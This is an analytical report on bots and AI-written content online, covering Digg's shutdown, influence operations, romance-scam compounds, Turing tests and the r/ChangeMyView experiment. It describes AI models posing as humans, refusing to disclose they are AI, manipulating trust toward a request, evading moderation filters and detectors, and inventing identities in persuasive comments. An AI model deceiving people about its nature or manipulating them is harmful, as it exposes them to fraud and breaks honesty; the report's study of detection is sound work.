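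Both count requests, and most requests only fetch a page. If a hundred people each read a hundred pages of a forum in a day and write all of its comments, and one crawler copies 10,000 pages that same day, half of the forum's traffic is automated even though no bot has posted anything. Traffic counts can also understate automated posting, because posting takes only a few requests. Spam accounts could write most of the comments on a site and make up very little of its traffic.

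The traffic figures are useful for questions about server costs, scraping and advertising, but measuring the share of posts or votes that come from bots requires examining the accounts.

### Digg's two months in the open

Digg, a site where users post links and vote on them, is the clearest recorded case of a service blaming bots for its closure. Kevin Rose launched it in 2004, and at its height it drew around 40 million visitors a month. In 2025 Rose bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. After several months of paid early access, the new Digg opened in public beta on 14 January 2026.

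Justin Mezzell, then Digg's chief executive, wrote in a farewell letter that the team immediately saw posts from search-optimisation spammers pointing out that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". A link posted there could therefore help a site's Google ranking even if no Digg user clicked it. Automated accounts followed within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of them, using its own tools and those of outside vendors, but Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes Mezzell as saying: "None of it was enough." Digg ranks links by votes, and the company could no longer tell which votes and comments were real.

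On 13 March, Digg announced that it was cutting its staff to a small core team, according to the Reuters report *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026). The site had become a single page containing Mezzell's letter. TechSpot (2026) dates the official shutdown to 14 March.

Digg also gave a second reason. Its post on X that day, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026), did not mention bots and said that the company had not found "the right product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted what it offered. According to TechSpot, the company had also underestimated how hard it is to draw users away from established sites such as Reddit. A company laying off staff has a motive to blame the state of the internet, and Mezzell did call the bots "an internet problem" in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac.

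The scale of the attack alone cannot explain Digg's failure. Over the same 58 days, Reddit would have removed almost 6 million accounts at its usual rate, while Digg banned tens of thousands, and Reddit stayed open. However, Reddit has far more staff, data and experience, and the count of bans leaves out the bots that Digg missed.

Spam and the shortage of real users probably made each other worse. Digg attracted spammers because of links it had earned over two decades, but it had only a few weeks to attract users who would vote honestly. Fifty fake votes outnumber the real ones on a post with twenty real votes, but hardly matter on a post with two thousand. With few real users, spammers could easily take over the rankings, and bad rankings gave newcomers little reason to stay. Digg might have coped with either problem separately, but that is a guess. It gave no figures for its active users,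 the share of votes from accounts it later banned, or the number of people who left because of spam.

It would be useful to compare the beta with the paid early access, because even a small fee makes thousands of accounts expensive. Mezzell described the flood as starting with the beta. But the fee may explain little of any difference, because an obscure site behind a paywall is also less useful to spammers than an open one.

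Digg came back in May 2026 without the open voting. It now aggregates news about AI by following 1,000 researchers, investors and journalists on X. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* notes that Rose, who has taken over as chief executive, did not explain how Digg keeps bots out. A list of 1,000 chosen people is much harder to flood than a public vote, although Digg now depends on X to keep those accounts genuine.

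### Foreign accounts on X and covert campaigns

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump but that X listed as based abroad. X placed MAGA Nation, an account with nearly 400,000 followers, in Eastern Europe, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with about a million followers in Nigeria.

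The locations of these accounts do not reveal whether software runs them or writes their posts, though many people called them bots. Humans could well have run many of them. X pays popular accounts according to the engagement they attract, and American politics attracts plenty, so money is as likely a motive as propaganda. The location can also be wrong, for example when someone travels or uses a VPN, a service that makes a connection seem to come from another country. Because users went looking for striking cases, their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such accounts are. The labels did expose false personas, though, whether people or software ran them.

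In July 2026 X posted live updates for 24 hours about its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). Such updates can show which tricks spammers are trying and how X responds. But as with removal counts, only X can tell how much of the spam got through.

Covert political campaigns are better documented, because the companies that find them often describe what the operators did and how far the campaigns spread. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that combined ChatGPT with older methods (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

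The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front. Its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have drawn little attention.

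In both campaigns, the part that spread furthest did so through real people, such as the centre's employees or the editors who accepted the articles. The comments, which are closest to what most people picture as bot activity, had the least effect. Two campaigns are a small sample, and OpenAI can describe only the operators it caught using its products. An official denial or a published article also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

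In Meta's cases, too, AI helped operators produce material but did not guarantee that people would pay attention to it. In late 2025, Meta removed an Iranian network in which some accounts posed as experts, including political scientists, and others amplified them. Meta says it acted before the network had built a real audience. A Russian network aimed AI-generated content disguised as grassroots news at sub-Saharan Africa, and a Pakistani network used AI to pick targets, write in several languages and make realistic video.

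### What outsiders can still check

Company records are good evidence that attacks happen and of the methods attackers use, and they give a rough minimum for the number of attempts. They cannot show how many bots a company missed. Outsiders also cannot reproduce Meta's estimates, because they lack access to the IP addresses and device records. Meta could settle much of the doubt by having outside reviewers re-examine a random sample of accounts under confidentiality, and by publishing how many views fake accounts received before it removed them.

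Outsiders can measure what users are shown. Meta told Parliament in written evidence that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation of the kind it gives for problems such as bullying. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback has twice estimated that prevalence from outside on several platforms, with consistent results. Its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) reports that about 24% of the misinformation identified on TikTok in the second round was AI-generated.

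That figure is a share of the misinformation on TikTok, not of all content there, and it does not show who ran the accounts. A method with a constant bias would also give the same answer twice, so the agreement between the two rounds does not confirm the method, although Science Feedback argues that it does. Other researchers can still repeat or challenge the published procedure, which they cannot do with a review inside Meta.

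Researchers can also use the technical traces that Meta publishes of some of the operations it removes to look for the same operators elsewhere. These traces lead only to operators Meta has already noticed, so finding the rest still means reading what suspicious accounts have posted.

This has become harder on Reddit, which now lets users hide their posting history. Moderators complained in January 2025 that bot farms were using it to conceal coordinated posting. Reddit's automated systems still have access to hidden histories, so the setting mainly hampers volunteers and researchers. One moderator suggested letting people hide their history only once their account is a year old, so that bot farms would have to spend more on each account.

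## Bots in online dating: scam workers' accounts and a week-long trial

Harmful messages on dating apps are private, unlike posts on a social network, so most of the evidence comes from the people who sent or received them. The fullest account is the study of romance-baiting scams by Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews showed that scam workers rely heavily on ChatGPT. The team also ran a week-long experiment in which a language model did the scammer's job.

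### How scam compounds divide the work

The team interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. They spoke only to people they had confirmed were physically safe, so the sample probably leans towards those who had already got out.

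Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages: hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers pretend to have texted a wrong number, or approach people from dating and social media profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100. They ask about the target's job, city, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply slowly or remain doubtful.

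Workers moved promising targets to encrypted apps and, one trafficking victim said, also persuaded them to delete their dating apps. The workers presented this as a way to show that the relationship was serious, but they did it because they knew their own dating accounts would soon change. A dating app that removes a fake profile a week later may therefore have no way to warn the person who matched with it.

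The second stage is weeks or months of daily conversation. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade the compound chose because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Once the target trusts the character, senior staff take over for the third stage. They introduce a fake investment site, let the target withdraw some early "profits", press for larger deposits and then invent fees that block any withdrawal. One worker said a copy of such a site costs a little over $200.

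In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff, or about 260 people, worked on the first two stages, where the job was conversation. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data that the division's personnel department confirmed. They also describe 87% of scam labour in general as conversational, but data from one division cannot support that broader claim. The evidence that scam workers split the work into stages is stronger, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs.

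The 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards had ChatGPT write replies, and they also routinely used language models to polish their own drafts and to translate. Translation lets workers write to victims in languages they don't speak, such as Arabic, Spanish or Italian. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance, and 30 of the 34 insiders mentioned using VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

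More ambitious uses were still at the pilot stage. Fewer than 35% of these insiders described using models to vary the opening texts, or having one worker answer several victims at once with generated replies. None described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. Face-swapping on short "verification" video calls, however, was already routine, so a brief call is weak evidence that a match is who they claim to be. (Fooling a hopeful person is not the same task as fooling an automated check such as Tinder's Face Check.)

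### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the trust-building alone. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was asked to chat on WhatsApp with two partners, one of which was a language model, for seven days. The chats were text only and were to last at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew and 22 finished.

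The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner had invented backgrounds, such as that of a freelance software engineer from Mumbai. They followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations were friendly rather than romantic.

The model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran inside a program that hid the usual signs of a chatbot. Each morning the program assembled a prompt from the character's background, the day's agenda, the last 20 messages and summaries of earlier days. It broke long replies into several short messages, added small typos and waited a few minutes before sending. If a participant went quiet, the program used a second model call to check whether the conversation had ended naturally, and sent a light check-in if it hadn't. The character went offline at night.

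The agenda also included steps leading up to the final request. On the fourth day, the character said it was ill to draw sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh, it asked the participant to download and try the app. The human partners made a similar request on the last day, but for a puzzle app and with a different pretext.

Afterwards, participants rated statements about each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements came from three published questionnaires on trust and connection, and one of them supplied two of the measures below.

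| Measure | What a typical statement asked | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether talking to the partner eased loneliness | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall average | All of the above | 0.007 |

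The model scored higher on every measure. If participants in general trusted the two kinds of partner equally, a gap in the overall score at least this large would occur in about 7 of every 1,000 such trials. Running five tests raises the odds of a false positive, so a common correction is to require a *p*-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. The differences in emotional trust and the overall score meet this stricter threshold. The clearest gain was in feeling heard, and the evidence that participants found the model more dependable is weaker.

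When the model asked participants to install the app, 46% complied, compared with 18% when the human asked. With 22 participants, that is about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test for it. Because everyone received both requests, the standard test counts only people who complied with one and not the other. If all four who complied with the human's request also complied with the model's, six people complied only with the model's and the *p*-value is 0.03. If none of the four did, it is 0.18. The result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

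The trial, with 22 participants, showed that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false human identity for a week and win the trust of people who talked to it daily. But 22 people are too few to measure how much better it was than a human scammer, and the comparison was uneven. The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. Participants also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model, so some of its advantage may have come from being more available rather than more persuasive, though a real operation would have that advantage too.

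The request was also nearly free of risk. Participants knew they were in a study, and their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a request to try a harmless app was easy to agree to. The result doesn't show how many would have sent their savings to an investment site. The trial also didn't test the opening stage of a scam, because participants had agreed to talk for 15 minutes a day, while most strangers who get a wrong-number text can ignore it.

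At the end, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly, a result that guessing would produce less than once in 10,000 attempts. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because oddities that participants had explained away now looked like evidence. One participant's AI partner had forgotten their name and blamed a bad memory. Another participant had asked whether their partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. The signs were apparently there during the chats, but participants expected a human and were not looking for them. When choosing, they could also compare the AI with a human partner, which a dating app user may not be able to do.

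Asking a model directly whether it was an AI didn't work. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the trial's instructions, then asked each model five such questions, including "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No response disclosed that it came from an AI. Those models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but a scammer needs only one model that won't disclose that it is an AI.

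### Why filters that read single messages fail

Companies that build on language models can screen conversations with moderation filters, programs that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send victims' real conversations to outside services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the first two stages of the scam. Three experts on the scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

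The filters detected none of the scams. Llama Guard flagged 2.0% of the dialogues, OpenAI's filter 18.8% and Perspective 1.6%, but every flag was for a harmless message. For example, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

Llama Guard did much better on other frauds. It flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of overpayment scams, in which a buyer claims to have paid too much and wants the difference back. Those messages contain threats or demands for money. Early romance-baiting messages contain neither, and an honest person could have sent nearly all of them. A filter cannot detect from a friendly question about someone's day that the sender is lying about who they are and why they are writing.

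Making the filters more sensitive would create a different problem. If a filter wrongly flags a share *f* of messages, the chance that it flags at least one message in a conversation of *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The dialogues had 30 to 50 turns a day, or roughly 280 over the week. If OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged only about 0.07% of messages, or one in 1,350, that alone would be enough to flag 18.8% of dialogues this long. It would then flag equally long conversations between honest couples about as often.

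Dating apps have more information than these filters did. Match (2019) described looking for stolen credit card numbers, blocking IP addresses from certain countries and having investigators review profiles. The test is therefore evidence against screening by message content, but it provides little evidence about a dating company's whole defence.

Gressel and colleagues suggest tracking how a conversation develops instead, looking for intimacy that grows quickly and is followed by a turn to money. This makes sense, but it requires access to the whole conversation. The dating app has only the opening, the rest is on an encrypted service, and the company behind the language model receives only what the worker pastes in. Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users ask their match to do small tasks that people do better than models, such as certain kinds of counting. These tasks could expose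 a bot, at least until models improve, but a scam worker who uses ChatGPT could do them himself.

### Honest users whose messages AI drafts

An honest dater might want the same help from ChatGPT that scam workers get, for example because they are shy or their match speaks another language. But the honest dater is someone the match could date, while the scam worker's character doesn't exist. A bot differs from both because no person reads the match's messages.

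A detector of AI-written text would flag honest users who draft their messages with AI as well as scam workers who do, and on most apps the honest users would presumably be far more numerous. Suppose that 1% of accounts belong to scammers who all use AI, and that 5% of the other users let AI draft their messages. Even a perfect text detector would then flag about five honest users for every scammer, so only about 17% of the accounts it flagged would belong to scammers.

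Even when a real person sends the messages, AI drafting can mislead a match about the sender's wit or attentiveness. One participant in the trial praised the model as "a very good listener", and someone who used a chatbot to seem like one might disappoint in person. But the trial tested a program that ran the whole conversation, not drafts that a person chooses and edits, so it gives no estimate of how much such drafts change a match's opinion.

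Survey figures on how many daters use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Someone who only used AI to check a profile's spelling would answer yes to "Have you used AI for dating?", and so would someone who let a model write every reply. A dating company that sells AI writing features has a reason to prefer this broad wording. A useful survey would ask separately about profiles, suggested replies, and AI-written messages sent without changes.

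### What victims report losing

Two US agencies publish annual losses to romance fraud. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, reported a 22% rise for 2025. Its notice (FTC, 2026) gives the total as $1.48 million, but this must be a slip for $1.48 billion, because losses had already reached $1.16 billion in the first nine months, across 55,604 reports, according to FTC data cited in Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*.

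The losses are very unequal. In the third quarter of 2025, a little over 11,200 people reported losing a total of $398 million. The average loss was about $35,500, roughly 16 times the median of $2,218, because a minority of victims lost far more than the rest.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has a lower total, $929.3 million in losses from 23,159 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre. Losses rose 38% from 2024, after barely changing the year before. People aged 60 and over made 44% of the complaints and suffered 63% of the losses. These figures are for the "confidence/romance" category, which also includes calls from fraudsters who pose as a grandchild in trouble. Adding the two agencies' totals could count some victims twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

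Both figures may leave out most romance-baiting. Its victims lose their money on a fake investment site, and the FBI counts cryptocurrency investment fraud separately, with $7.2 billion in losses for 2025. The FBI lists dating apps, text messages, social media and advertisements among the places where these frauds begin, but does not say how many begin on each.

The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI. It counted 626 for confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $19.0 million, or 2% of the category's total. More than a quarter of that came from calls that imitated a relative in distress. The insiders used ChatGPT so routinely that 2% is implausibly low as a measure of how often scammers use AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and they are unlikely to notice it in a well-translated message. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams.

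All of these totals leave out victims who never complain, some because they are ashamed and others because they don't yet know they are being scammed. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% didn't know.

Estimates that correct for underreporting are very large and differ widely. The FTC's adjusted estimate for all fraud in 2024 went as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion in losses reported to the FTC (2025). The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimated $148 billion for 2025, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Neither multiplier was made for romance fraud. The true multiplier for romance fraud might be higher because shame keeps victims from reporting, or lower because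 people have more reason to report the largest losses.

### The case against Match

Dating companies could use what they know about suspicious accounts to protect users, but they also earn money when a message persuades someone to subscribe. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) accused Match Group, which owns Match.com and Tinder, of putting subscription revenue ahead of protecting users on Match.com.

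People with free Match.com accounts could not read the messages they received. Instead, the site emailed them an advertisement ("He just emailed you!") inviting them to subscribe. Match also flagged some accounts as probably fraudulent. According to the FTC, between 2013 and mid-2018 Match held back a flagged account's messages to paying subscribers until it had finished a review, but let its messages to non-subscribers through, which triggered the advertisement. Someone who then subscribed might find a scammer's message, or a notice that the sender's profile was "unavailable".

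The FTC alleged that about 4 million such messages reached 2.25 million people between June 2016 and May 2018, and that more than 250,000 of them subscribed within 24 hours. Match's own analysis, which also counted winks, likes and other contacts from fraudulent accounts, found 499,691 subscriptions within a day. Some of those people would have subscribed anyway, and the complaint does not compare them with people who heard only from genuine users.

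Match later confirmed that 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent. The flag's precision was therefore high, at least by the company's own judgement, so poor detection does not explain the alleged practice.

Match replied that fraud is bad for business and that the FTC had misrepresented internal emails. It said that most of the flagged accounts were spammers and bots, not romance scammers. It also said that fraudulent accounts sent no more than 1% of emails on the site, and that it removed 96% of improper accounts within a day. The FTC had alleged that scammers made up as many as 25% to 30% of each day's new members. Match's and the FTC's figures could both be true, because short-lived accounts, like those Reddit removes, add little to the number present at any moment. But an account that lasts only a few hours can still send a message and trigger an advertisement.

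The court never decided whether the allegations were true. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, the judge permanently dismissed both claims about flagged messages on 24 March 2022. The dismissal was based on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The judge reasoned that the harmful material was the scammer's message, not Match's automatic email about it, and noted that any user's message triggered the same email, whether or not the account was flagged. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, called the ruling a "rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC.

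Under the ruling, at least in that court, a dating service could advertise a message from an account it already suspected without being liable for the deception. Doing so could still lose it users' trust, and Match says it has made it much harder for bots to contact people. The rest of the case ended in August 2025, when Match agreed to pay $14 million over its guarantees, its treatment of customers who disputed bills and its cancellation process. It admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) sets no rule for messages from flagged accounts and does not cover Tinder.

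## Can people tell? Experiments with human judges

Platforms rely partly on users to report accounts that look fake, which helps only if people can recognise a bot. Researchers have tested this by showing judges finished texts, letting them question an unseen partner, and putting them on a small social network full of bots. In nearly all of these tests, the judges knew that a machine might be involved, whereas people using a dating app or reading a feed are rarely warned of this.

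### Judging a text without asking questions

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They had language models of GPT-3's generation write dating profiles, professional profiles and profiles of people renting out their homes. The 4,600 participants read a mixture of these and profiles written by people, and marked the ones they thought a machine had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Accuracy changed little when participants were paid for correct answers in the dating experiment (51.6%) or given immediate feedback in the professional one (51.2%).

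The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce because they shared a set of rules, most of which were unreliable. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but machine-written profiles had about as many of both. They took long words, unusual word pairs and grammatical mistakes as signs of a machine, but all three were more typical of profiles written by people.

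Two of the participants' cues worked, because AI-written profiles were more often repetitive or nonsensical. A simple rule that flagged any profile other readers had marked as either was right 58.8% of the time. The text therefore contained some usable evidence, but the participants' other rules cancelled it out. Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI-written profiles that looked human by those rules. Participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the human-written profiles.

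Newer models write less nonsense, so the two useful cues have probably weakened. Later experiments show that writing to match people's expectations still fools them.

People do somewhat better when they can compare a real conversation with a fake one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants saw pairs of discussion threads, one real and one simulated by a language model. They picked the real thread 66% of the time when the other was simulated by GPT-4o and 56% when it was simulated by Llama 3 70B. Accuracy rose with thread length up to about eight posts but was close to chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost focus.

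Surfshark, a cybersecurity company, found a lower detection rate in a simulation with 1,722 participants. They spotted 38% of the bots with a friendly, reasonable tone and 50.2% of the hostile ones, according to the Korean news report *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다* (김, 2026), which has the 38% figure in its headline. These are a vendor's figures, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what share of real commenters participants also called bots.

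### Turing tests

In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI (UC San Diego, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*).

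The researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked it as the human in 73% of its games with this persona, but only 36% without it. Spammers write prompts too, so the higher score is the relevant one for spam. Llama 3.1 405B won 56% of its games with the same persona. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled judges 23% of the time. Some chose it because they did not expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic.

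Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games. If they had noticed no difference, they would have picked it about half the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. According to Jones and Bergen, judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did. GPT-4.5 had been told to play an introvert who uses slang, and the human partners had no such instructions.

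Judges mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models' training data covers both so thoroughly. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not consistently make judges more accurate.

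Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 in the five-minute games. Both the model and the game length changed, so the drop does not mean that GPT-5 is worse at posing as a person. Llama gives a cleaner comparison because it played games of both lengths. Among the online participants, it won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games. This hints that more time helps the judge, but the difference could easily be chance.

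Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, a language with far less text to learn from and whose written and spoken forms differ widely. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description the players received and had it write its own persona. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 could not decide. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result does not differ significantly from chance. With 36 games, though, the margin of error is wide enough that Finnish judges in general might identify the human about two-thirds of the time.

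Their analysis of the judges' reasons showed that judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish. One judge cited a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as evidence that the writer was human. Judges did better when they tested known weaknesses of language models, although that advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

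In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes, with no side-by-side comparison. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and called people human only 67% of the time. At those rates, judges would be right in about 57% of conversations if half the partners were machines.

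| Experiment | What the judge saw | Could the judge ask questions? | Machine | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | One profile at a time | No | Models of GPT-3's generation | 50–52% |
| *The Collective Turing Test* | A real and a simulated thread | No | GPT-4o; Llama 3 70B | 66%; 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | One chat partner | Yes, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | About 57% |
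| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | A person and a machine | Yes, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | A person and a machine | Yes, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | A person and a machine | Yes, no time limit | ChatGPT 5.2 | 47% |

Being able to ask questions did not reliably help judges. The table cannot isolate the effect of asking questions because the models differ from row to row, but the judges who could ask them faced models told to seem human, and a live conversation gives such a model more chances to do so. Results may differ for speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%.

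### Five days on a network with 80 bots

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bot detection in a setting closer to ordinary use than a Turing test, where a judge has one decision to make and nothing else to do. Their data come from an earlier experiment on DartPost, an imitation social network built for research. The experiment recruited 225 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, of whom 86 took part, 32 of them every day. Participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day on the site for five days, posting, liking and following. Each evening they listed any accounts they suspected of being bots, with a bonus for accuracy.

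The site also had 80 bots in four groups of 20. One group praised the US government's response to COVID-19, and the others promoted a wealth tax, a public health insurance plan and genetically modified food. The program behind each group had been trained in a simulated network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It earned points for gaining human followers and shifting opinions, and lost points when an automatic detector suspended one of its accounts. It could change how often a bot posted, whom the bot followed and how strongly it worded its posts. Each group started with five active bots and could replace suspended ones from the other 15.

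Participants reported 42 of the 80 bots and 31 of the 86 active real people at least once. These counts are derived from the published precision and recall. Requiring three reports before flagging an account raised precision from 58% to 67% but missed 16 of the 42 reported bots, and precision fell again at higher thresholds.

The participants did not get better with practice. On the first day they made only five reports, all wrong, and from the second day on their accuracy stayed flat. Nobody told them which reports were correct, so they had little to learn from. The same is presumably true of most people who report accounts on real platforms. Participants who liked and followed more bots were better at reporting them. La Gatta and colleagues think engaging with bots teaches people to recognise them, but someone who encounters many bots also has more of them to report.

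La Gatta and colleagues then compared the reports with three kinds of automatic classifier. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The participants' reports, weighted by each reporter's accuracy, had an F1 score of 0.582. Classifiers trained on older collections of Twitter bots scored between 0.14 and 0.68, but the highest scores are misleading. The top-scoring classifier labeled every account a bot, which gives a good F1 score when nearly half the active accounts are bots but is useless to a moderator. The best single classifier reached 0.749 after training on accounts from the experiment itself.

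The next table gives the main results as numbers of accounts. Its last column applies the precision formula from the start of the report to a site where 4% of accounts are bots, a more realistic share than DartPost's.

| Method | Bots caught (of 80) | Real people flagged (of 86) | Precision if 4% of accounts were bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one report | 42 | 31 | 6% |
| At least three reports | 26 | 13 | 8% |
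| Reports weighted by reporter's accuracy | 41 | 20 | 8% |
| Weighted average of classifiers | 54 | 11 | 18% |
| The same average plus human reports | 54 | 8 | 23% |

Adding human reports to the classifiers caught no extra bots but cleared three real people. The participants and the original classifiers agreed on only about half of the accounts, and real people flagged by one were often not flagged by the other, so averaging the two removes some false alarms. Still, the improvement is three accounts out of 166, and it could have disappeared in another week with other participants. La Gatta and colleagues report a larger gain, to an F1 of 0.801, for a more elaborate voting method, but the precision and recall they give for it produce an F1 of only about 0.74.

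The combined method also used information that a platform would lack. Its classifiers had trained on accounts from the same four campaigns, and it weighted each reporter using knowledge of which of that person's reports were correct. A platform could estimate reporters' accuracy by checking a sample of past reports, but it could not train on a new campaign before finding some of that campaign's accounts.

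The results on age and education are the most quotable but also the weakest. Participants aged 35 and over scored 0.570, compared with 0.344 for younger ones, and those without a master's degree scored 0.542, compared with 0.068 for those with one. The older group had only 25 people and the group without a master's degree only 14, so one or two diligent reporters could have produced either difference. The score of 0.068 also suggests that the 72 people with master's degrees reported hardly any bots, which could reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of skill. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age or education in much larger groups.

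### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

All the judges so far were looking for machines, except the volunteers in the week-long dating trial, who had still agreed to take part in a study. The best-known test on people who had no warning took place on Reddit, without their consent.

On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who has a change of mind awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and described how the system worked. It had three versions:

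- a generic one;
- a personalised one, which received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics that another model had drawn from the author's posting history;
- one that had trained on comments that earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, ran a tournament between them with a language model as the judge, and posted the winner after a random delay.

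The researchers reported their results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. Each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidate replies, while few human commenters write that many drafts.

Many of the comments also used the cues that misled participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65% of the comments appealed to invented personal experience and 43% falsely claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group.

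The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people can recognize AI-written comments. The researchers did not ask a sample of readers whether they thought the commenter was human. They also posted no human-written comments from similar new accounts, which would have shown how often users mistake human strangers for bots. The data don't show users who suspected a bot and scrolled past. A delta shows that a poster found a comment convincing, but the poster may still have wondered who wrote it.

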